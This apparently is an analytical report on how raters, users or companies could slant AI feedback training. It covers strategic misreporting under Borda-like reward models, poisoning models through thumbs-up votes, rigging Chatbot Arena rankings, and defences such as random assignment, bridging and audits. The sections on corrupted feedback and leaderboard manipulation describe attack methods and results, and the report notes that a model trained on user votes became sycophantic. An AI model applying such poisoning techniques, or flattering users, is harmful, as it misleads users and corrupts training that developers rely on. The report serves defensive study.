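Even perfect audits would miss bias in the rulebook itself, because auditors measure whether moderators follow it. For example, a social network might ban calling immigrants criminals but allow people to call border guards criminals. If it receives 100 posts of each kind and its moderators apply the rules correctly 95% of the time, they remove 95 of the posts about immigrants and five of the posts about guards. The auditors score them 95% on both groups. A moderator who thought the rule unfair and treated both insults alike would be right about only one group and score about 50% overall.

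More audits would make this bias worse, because they would bring the moderators' decisions closer to a lopsided rule. Audits would have the same effect on AI raters working from lopsided instructions.

Unequal removals do not prove that a rule is unfair. Macpherson describes a 2020 study of YouTube which found that comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as misinformation and calls for violence. This is good evidence that the comments' politics were not the direct cause. But the study treated YouTube's reasons for removing comments as justified, so it could not test whether the rules themselves favoured one side.

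Another study that Macpherson cites comes closer to such a test. It found that conservative users were more likely to be suspended, and that they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. The difference in sharing remained when groups made up only of Republicans judged the sites' quality, which makes the standard much harder to dismiss as partisan.

Companies could examine their own rules in a similar way, either by swapping the political groups in sample posts and checking whether the rules lead to the same decision, or by asking people from each side to judge the rules before moderators have to apply them. Some differences would be justified, for example by a law that protects only one group, but the company would at least have to explain them.

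The people who write the rules are under political pressure too. In an interview that Hendrix transcribed, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company had faced years of pressure to remove more content, including from the Biden administration over Covid, but insisted that the earlier decisions had been Meta's own. He said Donald Trump's return to office gave Meta an opportunity to remove less. Liberals and conservatives will disagree about which of these changes was an improvement, but auditors checking the moderators would have found nothing wrong with either.

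## What is known about manipulating AI feedback

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an organised political campaign among the people who rate AI answers. The evidence that one could work comes from mathematics and from experiments, mostly on small models or simulated votes. In the best-documented case of political influence over AI raters, the pressure came from their employer.

### What raters are known to have done

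OpenAI still relies on many human raters. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. The agencies that manage them have more than 10,000 contractors and audit their staff for such shortcuts. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compares these workers to Google's search raters.

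These contractors seem to have wanted to save effort, and neither report mentions politics. But if many raters copy their opinions from the same chatbot, their labels could lean the same way without any coordination. Political misreporting would also be harder to catch than copying, because it looks just like honest bias.

Supervision is often strict. A former rater wrote in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, that reviewers scored the work and that the company threatened to remove people whose work was too poor or too slow. The rater also described colleagues who knew one another and a supervisor who led their discussions, so at least some raters have a chance to organise. According to a WIRED report quoted on Slashdot, contractors who rate Google's AI answers for GlobalLogic tried to form a union in 2025 and say the company crushed the attempt.

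The lack of known campaigns to manipulate AI feedback is weak evidence that none has happened, since outsiders can't see the labels. Activists also have easier ways to influence a chatbot. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots say about American elections. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Its owner got these citations without rating any chatbot answers, though a citation does not prove that the site changed an answer's slant.

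### Why exaggeration can pay

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. This gives raters a reason to misreport, because they can help their favourite answer by pretending to dislike its main rival more than they do.

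Suppose 100 raters compare a favourable, a critical and a useless answer about a tax proposal. Sixty prefer the favourable answer to the critical one, the other 40 prefer the critical one, and everyone puts the useless answer last. Then the 40 critics start claiming that the useless answer is better than the favourable one.

| Answer | Score if everyone is honest | Score if the 40 critics exaggerate |
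|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 80% | 60% |
| Critical | 70% | 70% |
| Useless | 0% | 20% |

The critical answer now comes first, although 60 of the 100 raters still choose the favourable answer when they compare the two directly. Only 21 of the critics needed to exaggerate. The lie is fairly easy to catch because nobody honestly prefers a useless answer, but it would be much harder if the third answer were merely a bit dull.

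The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. If a prompt has two answers, an answer's Borda score is its share of the vote, and a rater gains nothing on that prompt by lying. But reward models apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so a lie about one comparison can still affect another.

Minorities who give honest feedback can also lose out, because a label doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The few students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain, so they would have an understandable reason to exaggerate in their feedback.

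The same researchers built a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They trained it on two sets of labels, one from people told to prefer helpful answers and the other from people told to prefer harmless ones. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on each set separately. A company could use this method to find answers that divide its raters, but not to tell whether those raters are honest.

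### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

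In one of their examples, one rater cares only about how detailed an answer is, and a second cares only about how polite it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1.0 to the pair and B is worth 0.75, so the method chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A seems to be worth nothing to that rater and only 0.5 to the pair. B's total is still 0.75, so B wins. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

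Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make a model almost worthless to the raters as a group. Their proof applies to a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then tries to maximise the average benefit. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's labels, so one rater among thousands has little influence. The result is more worrying for methods that try to represent individual raters' views more faithfully, since they may also give a dishonest rater more power.

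Making a method fully strategyproof has a high price. If there are $k$ raters, then in the worst case:

$$\frac{\text{average benefit from a strategyproof method}}{\text{average benefit from the best possible model}} \leq \frac{1}{k}$$

With ten raters, a strategyproof method cannot guarantee more than a tenth of the benefit they could have had. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections. Under this theorem, roughly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide everything or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want what everyone else hates, and both options may be bad. Most real disagreements would be less extreme, so this limit does not predict how much quality a company would lose.

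Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality of an answer and takes the median across raters. It then chooses the model that does best when those estimates are interpreted cautiously. Someone who already values politeness less than the median rater cannot lower the median by pretending to hate it. Lying can still help a rater slightly because the estimates are imperfect, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater supplies about four times as many labels.

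More raters improve the result by bringing the median closer to the average, but they also increase another part of the possible error unless each rater provides more labels. If the number of raters doubled, each would have to provide about four times as many labels to keep that part from growing. The guarantees also assume that a rater's opinion is a weighted sum of known qualities, which is a big simplification for political answers.

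A median protects well against one person with extreme demands but much less well against a group. If honest raters split evenly into two camps, a few raters working together could move the median from one camp to the other. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of systems that learn how to combine people's preferences, An and Du (2026) list resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

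### Experiments with corrupted feedback

Early experiments assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied a dishonest rater who ranks malicious text above better answers. *PoisonBench* (2024) compared how vulnerable different models and training methods are to corrupted data. Ordinary chatbot users have less access, but they can often give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down.

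In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether those votes could teach a model false facts. They invented an animal called a "wag", asked a small model to choose at random between a planted statement and a harmless one, and upvoted the planted one. They then trained the model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attack. On multiple-choice questions, the share of planted answers rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with a slightly better version of the attack. The share reached 97% when the researchers wrote the training examples themselves. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only overall ability would probably have missed the problem.

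The team also planted fake financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the American stock market. Adding 1,000 corrupted votes to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the attack's success rate from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%, even though the corrupted share had fallen from a third to an eleventh.

These figures probably overstate the danger to political answers on a popular chatbot. The ordinary votes were about unrelated subjects, so they did not contradict the planted claims, and the model had already been trained on those votes. On a real service, people from the other side would vote the opposite way on an answer about abortion. But a false claim about a little-known local candidate might meet almost no opposition, like the sentences that Tech for Palestine volunteers added to Wikipedia's article on a supermarket chain. Hilel and colleagues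 also used a seven-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, and did not attack a live product.

User votes have harmed a live product even without an attack. Hilel and colleagues note OpenAI's disclosure that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made one of its models "sycophantic", meaning too eager to flatter and agree with people. This required no coordination because enough users liked being agreed with.

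### Votes on model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous, randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models. Companies use the rankings to evaluate and design new models, so a distorted ranking could influence what they build.

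Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple program could usually recognise a chosen model from the words in its answer with more than 95% accuracy. The team then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, equal to about 0.2% of the recorded total.

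Random assignment slowed the attack but did not stop it. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the chosen model rarely came up and the attacker skipped most other pairs. A paid rater who skipped that many tasks would soon attract attention. Chatbot Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking, and worked with the researchers on defences such as logins and limits on voting.

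An attacker may not need to skip so many pairs, because votes on contests between a model's rivals can also improve its rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this by adding 20,000 dishonest votes in an idealised simulation. Models rose by an average of four places when the attacker voted only on pairs that included them, and by about ten when the attacker voted on every pair.

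Rankings can be fragile even if everyone votes honestly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They looked for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the top model. A ranking based on experts' comparisons of models' answers to carefully designed prompts was less fragile.

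These percentages do not apply directly to an AI feedback pipeline. A leaderboard ranks models, so a tiny change in scores can swap two that are nearly equal. The same change in a reward model would usually shift the trained AI's behaviour only slightly. To produce a noticeable political slant, an attacker would probably need to control a much larger share of the labels on the relevant subjects.

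### Labels that are already unstable

Researchers looking for manipulation have no perfectly reliable set of honest labels to compare against. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. They compare this to old surveys in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

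In an analysis of two datasets of people's judgments about AI, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors tended to lean in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out.

The new verdicts were not necessarily better. Consistent people may differ from inconsistent ones in other ways, including their politics, and they can be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent while answering different questions.

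The result still matters for capture because it shows how much the choice of whose labels count can affect the verdicts. A company that wanted a different verdict on many contested prompts might get it by changing its quality filter, without altering any labels. The filter could also help an organised group, because an activist who always supports the same side would pass a consistency test. If five of 100 raters were activists and the company removed 30 inconsistent raters, the activists' share would rise from 5% to about 7%.

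### Political instructions from the company

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its chatbot Grok. It drew on internal documents and on conversations with seven current and former employees. In one document, xAI told its human raters, whom it calls "tutors", to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", such as ChatGPT.

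The instructions also contained more neutral advice. According to CBS News, Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it was also not supposed to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The second rule could apply to a scientific question with a clear answer, but in politics someone has to decide which debates have only one reasonable side.

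The documents are good evidence of what xAI asked its tutors to do, but they do not show how closely the tutors complied or how much their work changed Grok. This was not capture, because xAI wrote the rules itself. It would not be capture either if a company told its raters to look out for right-wing ideology. CBS News notes that AI developers generally write detailed manuals setting out their preferred ethical positions, but outsiders have seen too few of these manuals to say how unusual xAI's was.

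A company can also change a chatbot's politics without using raters. In July 2025, xAI changed the internal instructions that guide Grok's answers, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that some users then complained about its politics. Editing an instruction like that is much faster than collecting thousands of new labels and retraining the model.

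### When AI does the rating

AI companies increasingly use AI models to do some of the rating. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this, *constitutional AI*, in 2022. People still judged which answers were more helpful, but a model judged which were less harmful, based on a list of written principles. Its choices replaced human preference labels in training.

Current pipelines use both human and AI raters, though companies rarely say how much each does. People write the principles and manuals that human reviewers or AI systems use to judge answers. OpenAI still uses contractors as raters. People may also train the AI raters. According to a WIRED report quoted on Slashdot, GlobalLogic seemed to be using its human raters to train a Google system that could rate answers automatically and eventually replace them.

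Replacing human raters with an AI rater leaves fewer people for an organised group to recruit or infiltrate, but each remaining person may have more influence. If a company replaced 5,000 human raters with an AI rater and kept 50 people to train and check it, five allies of the group would make up 10% of the workforce instead of 0.1%. Any slant they taught the AI rater could then affect every answer it judged.

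The people who write the principles gain even more influence when an AI does the rating. Human raters read a vague or slanted sentence in different ways, and some ignore it. An AI rater is likely to apply it more uniformly to millions of answers, and an audit against the same principles would find little wrong. Fewer people would also see the instructions. The public learned about xAI's document partly because employees talked to a reporter, and far fewer employees could do so at a company that gave the same document only to an AI rater.

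## Which defences carry over to AI feedback

An AI company that pays its raters has some advantages over Wikipedia and X. It can check who the raters are, put rules in their contracts, choose which answers they judge and include hidden test questions. But its pool of raters may be small, and its data are usually secret, so the public can't check the labels for mistakes. A reward model also applies what it learns to other prompts, so a slant in labels about taxes could spread to answers about welfare.

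Some of the older defences should therefore work better in AI feedback than in their original setting, but others depend on an audience that AI companies do not have.

### Random assignment

Random assignment works best when the pool of raters is large and they can't turn down much of the work. Paid raters who are assigned comparisons by a company usually can't turn down much, but the pool isn't always large.

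Suppose a company has 50 raters, and four of them are activists who have agreed to favour one side on every political question. Three raters judge each pair of answers, and the majority decides. If the company picks the three at random, the activists hold a majority on only 1.4% of items:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\times 46 + \binom{4}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}} = \frac{276 + 4}{19{,}600} \approx 0.014$$

Activists can still influence the result without a majority. On a question that splits the honest raters evenly, a lone activist needs one of the other two panel members to agree, which happens 75% of the time. About 21% of panels contain exactly one activist. Over all panels, the activists' side wins 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no activists.

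If raters could pick their own items, two activists would be enough to control a panel. The four activists could then work in pairs and decide every political item they chose.

Training can magnify the small shift from 50% to 56%. A reward model fitted to those majority decisions would score the activists' preferred kind of answer about 0.24 higher than the alternative. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the same illustrative figure as before, the trained model would in theory give the preferred kind about 92% of the time. Taking a majority vote first strengthens a small organised group when everyone else is divided. If the company instead trained on every rater's label separately, the activists' side would get 54% of the labels, and the 92% would fall to 83%.

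The activists achieve much less when most honest raters disagree with them. If 80% of honest raters prefer the other answer, the activists raise their side's chance of winning from about 10% to 17%.

A larger pool of raters also helps. Among 500 raters, the same four activists would win only 50.6% of the evenly split questions. But real pools can be small. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, described a team of about 40 contractors chosen with a screening test. Even a company with thousands of raters may have only a few dozen who speak Finnish or understand tax law.

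Users choose which answers to give a thumbs up or thumbs down, so random assignment does not protect their feedback. A company could borrow X's newest check, which Selvam and colleagues helped design, and compare votes that people volunteer with votes it requests. It could have its paid raters judge a random sample of the answers that users voted on. If users and raters disagreed sharply on one subject, the company could investigate before training on the users' votes.

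A company can also test its pipeline by attacking it. It could relabel 8% of its political comparisons as activists would, retrain the model and measure how far the answers move. Researchers who use AI to design auctions similarly use software to search for the lie that would profit a bidder most. An and Du warn that this search can miss the most profitable lie, which makes an auction look safer than it is. A company that simulated only crude activists could likewise underestimate how far more skilled ones could move its model.

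### Entry checks and contracts

Entry thresholds work by making extra accounts expensive. X asks for a phone number, which costs an attacker about $3 a month. An employer can ask for identity documents and hold an interview, which would make it much harder for one person to pose as ten. But AI companies often leave hiring to agencies, so the check is then only as reliable as the agency that carries it out.

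A real person with a hidden aim is harder to keep out. Cyrus Shepard passed Google's rater test despite his interest in search rankings, and an activist could pass it too and be paid for the work.

X's entry test for AI note writers gives some idea of what such tests filter out. It checks an account's latest 50 notes for working links, abuse and opinionated writing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that 65 accounts began the test. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published anything, and only five failed on quality. These were software accounts, not raters, but the test mostly seems to have lost people who didn't follow through, and a committed activist would follow through.

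Sanctions for coordination require evidence of a plan and someone with the power to act on that evidence. AI companies have that power, since they can dismiss a contractor without a hearing and delete all of that person's labels if they can identify them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference data available for analysis do not reliably identify raters and often lack detailed records of who received which task. Companies may keep better records privately. A company without such records would have to discard everyone's labels to be sure of removing those from a few people.

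Getting evidence of coordination is the harder part. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee relied on leaked messages, private reports and technical data, much of which came from people who cared about the articles. A contractor who sees a suspicious group chat may not care about the work in that way and could fear losing the job for reporting it. A confidential way to report coordination would help, particularly if it bypassed the agency that employs the suspects.

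Any rule against coordination should also be narrow. Raters have good reasons to talk to one another, including about pay. Forbidding them to agree on how they will judge political answers would address capture. A ban on all group chats would mainly stop them from organising over wages, and raters who wanted to coordinate their judgments would use an app that the company can't see.

### Spotting raters who move together

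X's check for accounts that rate the same notes together only works if those accounts have many rated items in common, and random assignment makes that unlikely. In the 50-rater pool, two particular raters would both judge only about 25 of 10,000 items. If one item in 20 were political, they would share about one political item.

A company can fix this by giving all raters some of the same political items, mixed in with the rest of their work. Agreement alone would still prove little, since honest raters with similar politics also agree. The company could also look for raters who share odd choices, such as preferring the same rambling answers when they flatter one party, just as teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers.

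Hidden test questions usually have an agreed answer, so they catch carelessness better than political bias. A test for political bias could show a rater ten pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair leaning towards one party and the other towards its rival. A rater with no preference would favour the same party all ten times in only about one test in 500.

An honest partisan would fail this test as badly as an activist, but the company doesn't need to know why a rater failed. It could give that person less political work, much as Wikipedia's balanced editing restriction limits what editors do without ruling on their motives. The danger is that the staff who write the test may wrongly think their own side's answers are as good as the other side's. Raters from the other side would then fail more often and lose influence.

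The company should also retrain the reward model without a suspected group's labels before it punishes anyone. If the scores barely change, it can investigate without hurrying. If they change a lot, it can hold back the model while it investigates, whereas Wikipedia and X usually discover a campaign after readers have seen the result.

### Panels with both sides

A company can only build a mixed panel if it knows its raters' politics. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported the contractors' ages, nationalities and education but not their political views. A company could ask, but an activist could lie, and many honest people would not want to tell their employer. The company could also estimate raters' politics from their past labels, as X does, though a group that planned ahead could fake those.

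Lying about their politics could be especially useful to raters when one side is scarce. Suppose ten of the 50 raters say they are conservative, and four of those ten are activists, whatever their real politics. If the company reserves a seat for a conservative on every panel, the activists will fill 40% of those seats. If it picked panels of three at random, only about 23% would include an activist.

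Panels also need to combine their votes differently. In the moderation experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, mixed teams did better when one vote was enough to mark a tweet as political, and majority voting did not help. Preference labels have no equivalent of the one-vote rule, because every vote for answer A is a vote against answer B.

The nearest equivalent would be to treat a comparison as disputed whenever the two sides of a panel disagree. The company could drop disputed comparisons from training, but the model would then keep whatever slant it already had on those subjects. It would be better to write a third answer and see whether both sides prefer it to the first two. That would cost the company more, and some questions have no answer that both sides would prefer.

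### Bridging as a training signal

Bridging depends on a long record of who usually disagrees with whom. X has that record because many volunteers rate the same notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by academics and X engineers, proposed using this record to train AI models that write notes. This is the "reinforcement learning from community feedback" that Jay Baxter described at TED.

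Li and colleagues' reward model would predict how several kinds of rater would each judge a draft note, instead of predicting one overall preference. Software would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, and training would push the writer towards drafts with high expected intercepts. They contrast this with ordinary training on human feedback, which often uses simple choices between two answers by a small group of labellers.

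Ordinary training and bridging can favour different drafts. Suppose 95% of left-wing raters and 35% of right-wing raters would approve of one draft, and 70% of each side would approve of another. If 80% of the labellers are left-wing, the first draft gets 83% approval and the second gets 70%, so ordinary training favours the first. The simplified version of X's formula averages the two sides' approval rates and subtracts 0.17, which gives the first draft 0.48 and the second 0.53. Bridging therefore favours the second draft, whatever share of the labellers is left-wing.

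Li and colleagues warn that a model that learns to please raters may write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. It could also produce more notes than people have time to rate. They suggest limiting blandness by giving some reward for new approaches, and helping raters find a note's flaws by having AI models argue for and against it. They also want stronger checks that each account belongs to a different person and that its ratings reflect that person's real views. Without them, a group could build false rating histories and train the reward model to misrepresent what each side wants.

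X can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, and it usually does, but a chatbot asked about abortion has to reply somehow. Training it only on answers that both sides like could teach it to avoid the subject.

### What happened when X tried it

X has since put part of the proposal into practice. Its Community Writer uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues describe this training in general terms, as drawing on what people had previously found helpful, so it may not follow the 2025 proposal exactly. In June 2026, Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Human raters still decide which of its notes appear.

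But software rejects most drafts before those raters see them. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, the writer drafted about 240,000 notes that month. By Miller and colleagues' figures, about 3,600 were good enough for X to display, out of about 40,000 that reached volunteers. The filters that kept the rest from reaching them include a model trained to predict whether raters will approve of a note. If an organised group had distorted the ratings used in training, the filters could keep applying its preferences to new drafts after the group had left.

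The writer also chooses its subjects partly by predicting success. X's users nominate posts by requesting a note or asking Grok whether something is true, and another model estimates which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Only 17% of posts in the largest nominated group pass this filter. This saves volunteers from rating notes that have little chance of being displayed, but it would tend to steer the writer away from claims on which left and right are deadlocked. A chatbot trained in a similar way could learn that it is safest not to answer political questions.

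Early ratings also have more influence now. The writer deletes its own notes when it predicts they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings, and volunteers can no longer see a deleted note. A few hostile early raters might therefore get a good note deleted before most raters saw it. Miller and colleagues tested how well the model predicts a note's final status, but that doesn't test whether it can withstand such an attack.

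Studies disagree about whether notes written by AI reach agreement more often than notes written by people. The R Street Institute found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of notes by AI accounts and 8.9% of notes by people. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found the opposite, with 13% of AI notes displayed and 18% of human ones.

Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because the human notes were on the same posts as the AI notes. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people, using 108,169 ratings. But their writer was at a disadvantage because X gave it posts only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula holds down the scores of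 notes with few ratings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, individual ratings of AI notes were about 0.10 higher than those of human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. This difference matters for bridging because a note needs support from both sides. When Li and Bakker included only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but there was no statistically significant difference in how many AI and human notes would have appeared.

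Together, these results suggest that AI can write notes at least as acceptable as people's and produce far more of them. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing them. Yet NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked false claims about the 2026 American midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Producing more notes has not solved the problem of getting people to agree on the most partisan claims.

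The experiment has also concentrated power. DiResta reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all displayed notes in September 2026. Miller and colleagues say X's AI writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as its competitors. But X can run its own models cheaply and search its own posts for evidence, while outsiders have to pay for that access. DiResta found that about 9% of X's AI notes earned a helpful rating, in line with other leading AI writers, so X's accounts dominate more through volume than quality.

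### Seeking agreement on the rules

A company can apply bridging to its principles instead of to individual answers. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The two organisations favoured statements with support across the opinion groups that emerged from the voting, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules.

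Inviting a sample of the public to vote makes it much harder for activists to flood the vote. It also guards against slanted principles, which checks on raters cannot do. But the organisers had to remove unsuitable statements, merge similar ones and turn the rest into instructions, which gave them some influence over the outcome.

Agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be impartial, but liberals and conservatives could still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is impartial. Before claiming substantial agreement, a company would need to test the principles on real answers, again with people from both sides.

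### What companies disclose

Outsiders have little information about how AI companies choose and check their raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, found that companies are most opaque about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models after release. The raters' preference labels are part of that training data.

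Companies also differ in how much they contribute to transparency assessments. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports for the index, while its researchers prepared the reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that monitors developers' practices, found that the developers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

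Much of what the public knows about today's raters therefore comes from workers and reporters. Their accounts of OpenAI's contractors and xAI's tutors do not include how many raters judged political answers or whether anyone compared labels from left-wing and right-wing raters.

Companies can disclose more, as X has done with its note writer. X has published the note writer's code and the full prompts for its writing models and filters, and it releases volunteers' ratings. Outsiders can therefore check whether a prompt contains a political instruction, which they cannot do for most AI feedback pipelines.

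### Whether secrecy protects better

Secrecy makes a rating system harder to manipulate, because an attacker would have to guess how it combined ratings. X publishes its ratings and code, which an attacker can study to work out how to fake agreement.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI feedback than for X, because a contractor who knows exactly how the company combines labels still cannot choose which answers to judge. Secrecy also does little against insiders, since raters have read the manual and the employees who write it know even more. Google's search-rating manual is public, and this has led to no known campaign among its raters.

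Companies should keep hidden test questions, panel assignments and the thresholds for flagging suspicious raters secret. To help critics, they could publish the manual, the size of each pool and the rate at which raters from different sides disagree, which would be much less useful to an attacker. They could also release a sample of labels months after training. X publishes its ratings after only 48 hours, which leaves an attacker time to use them while a note is still open.

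Releasing labels would carry a privacy risk. In a pool of 40, a long history of labels might let colleagues recognise a rater, and people who rate answers about abortion or Gaza could face harassment. The company could give raters a new random identifier for each batch, but that would make it harder for outsiders to spot a group that works together across batches. The company could let independent auditors see the full records in confidence.

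Even complete openness would not recreate Wikipedia's main protection, readers who notice errors and can do something about them. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article at the same time sees the same text. Chatbot users get separate answers in private, so someone who gets a slanted one can't easily tell whether it was an accident. Researchers can find the slant by asking a model the same political question hundreds of times, but they still won't know whether it came from the raters, the manual or something else in training.

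### Who could overrule a captured system

Appealing to outsiders eventually worked against the Croatian Wikipedia's administrators because those outsiders did not owe their positions to the group, could read the evidence and had the power to act.

An AI company can play that role when its raters are the problem, and it could act in weeks instead of years. A rater who suspects colleagues or a supervisor should be able to complain to someone at the company who doesn't manage the project.

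If the slant comes from the company, nobody has a comparable role. Users can complain, switch to another chatbot or talk to a journalist, but they can't order the company to show them its labels or change its manual. An independent auditor could see the records, but if the company hired the auditor and could ignore the findings, it would still be judging itself. For an appeal to be effective, the auditor would need at least the right to publish the findings.

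The table compares the defences as they would apply to paid raters in a typical AI feedback pipeline.

| Defence | What made it work elsewhere | Does AI feedback have it? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A large pool whose members cannot choose targets | Usually, but some pools are small | Carries over |
| Entry thresholds | Extra accounts cost time or money | Yes, though patient activists get paid to wait | Carries over against fake raters |
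| Sanctions for coordination | Evidence of a plan, and someone who can act on it | Companies can act, but evidence is scarce | Carries over with changes: record who gave each label and protect people who report |
| Detecting raters who move together | The same accounts meet on many items | Rarely, because of random assignment | Carries over with changes: give raters some of the same items |
| Mixed panels | Known politics and a suitable way to combine votes | Often neither | Carries over with changes: look for answers both sides accept |
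| Bridging | Long, overlapping rating histories, and the option of showing nothing | Mostly no | Carries over with changes: collect shared ratings and reward useful answers as well as agreement |
| Public rules and records | Outsiders who can read the record and want to | Mostly no | Fails at present |
| Outside appeal | An independent body with evidence and power | Only against raters, not against the company | Fails at present |
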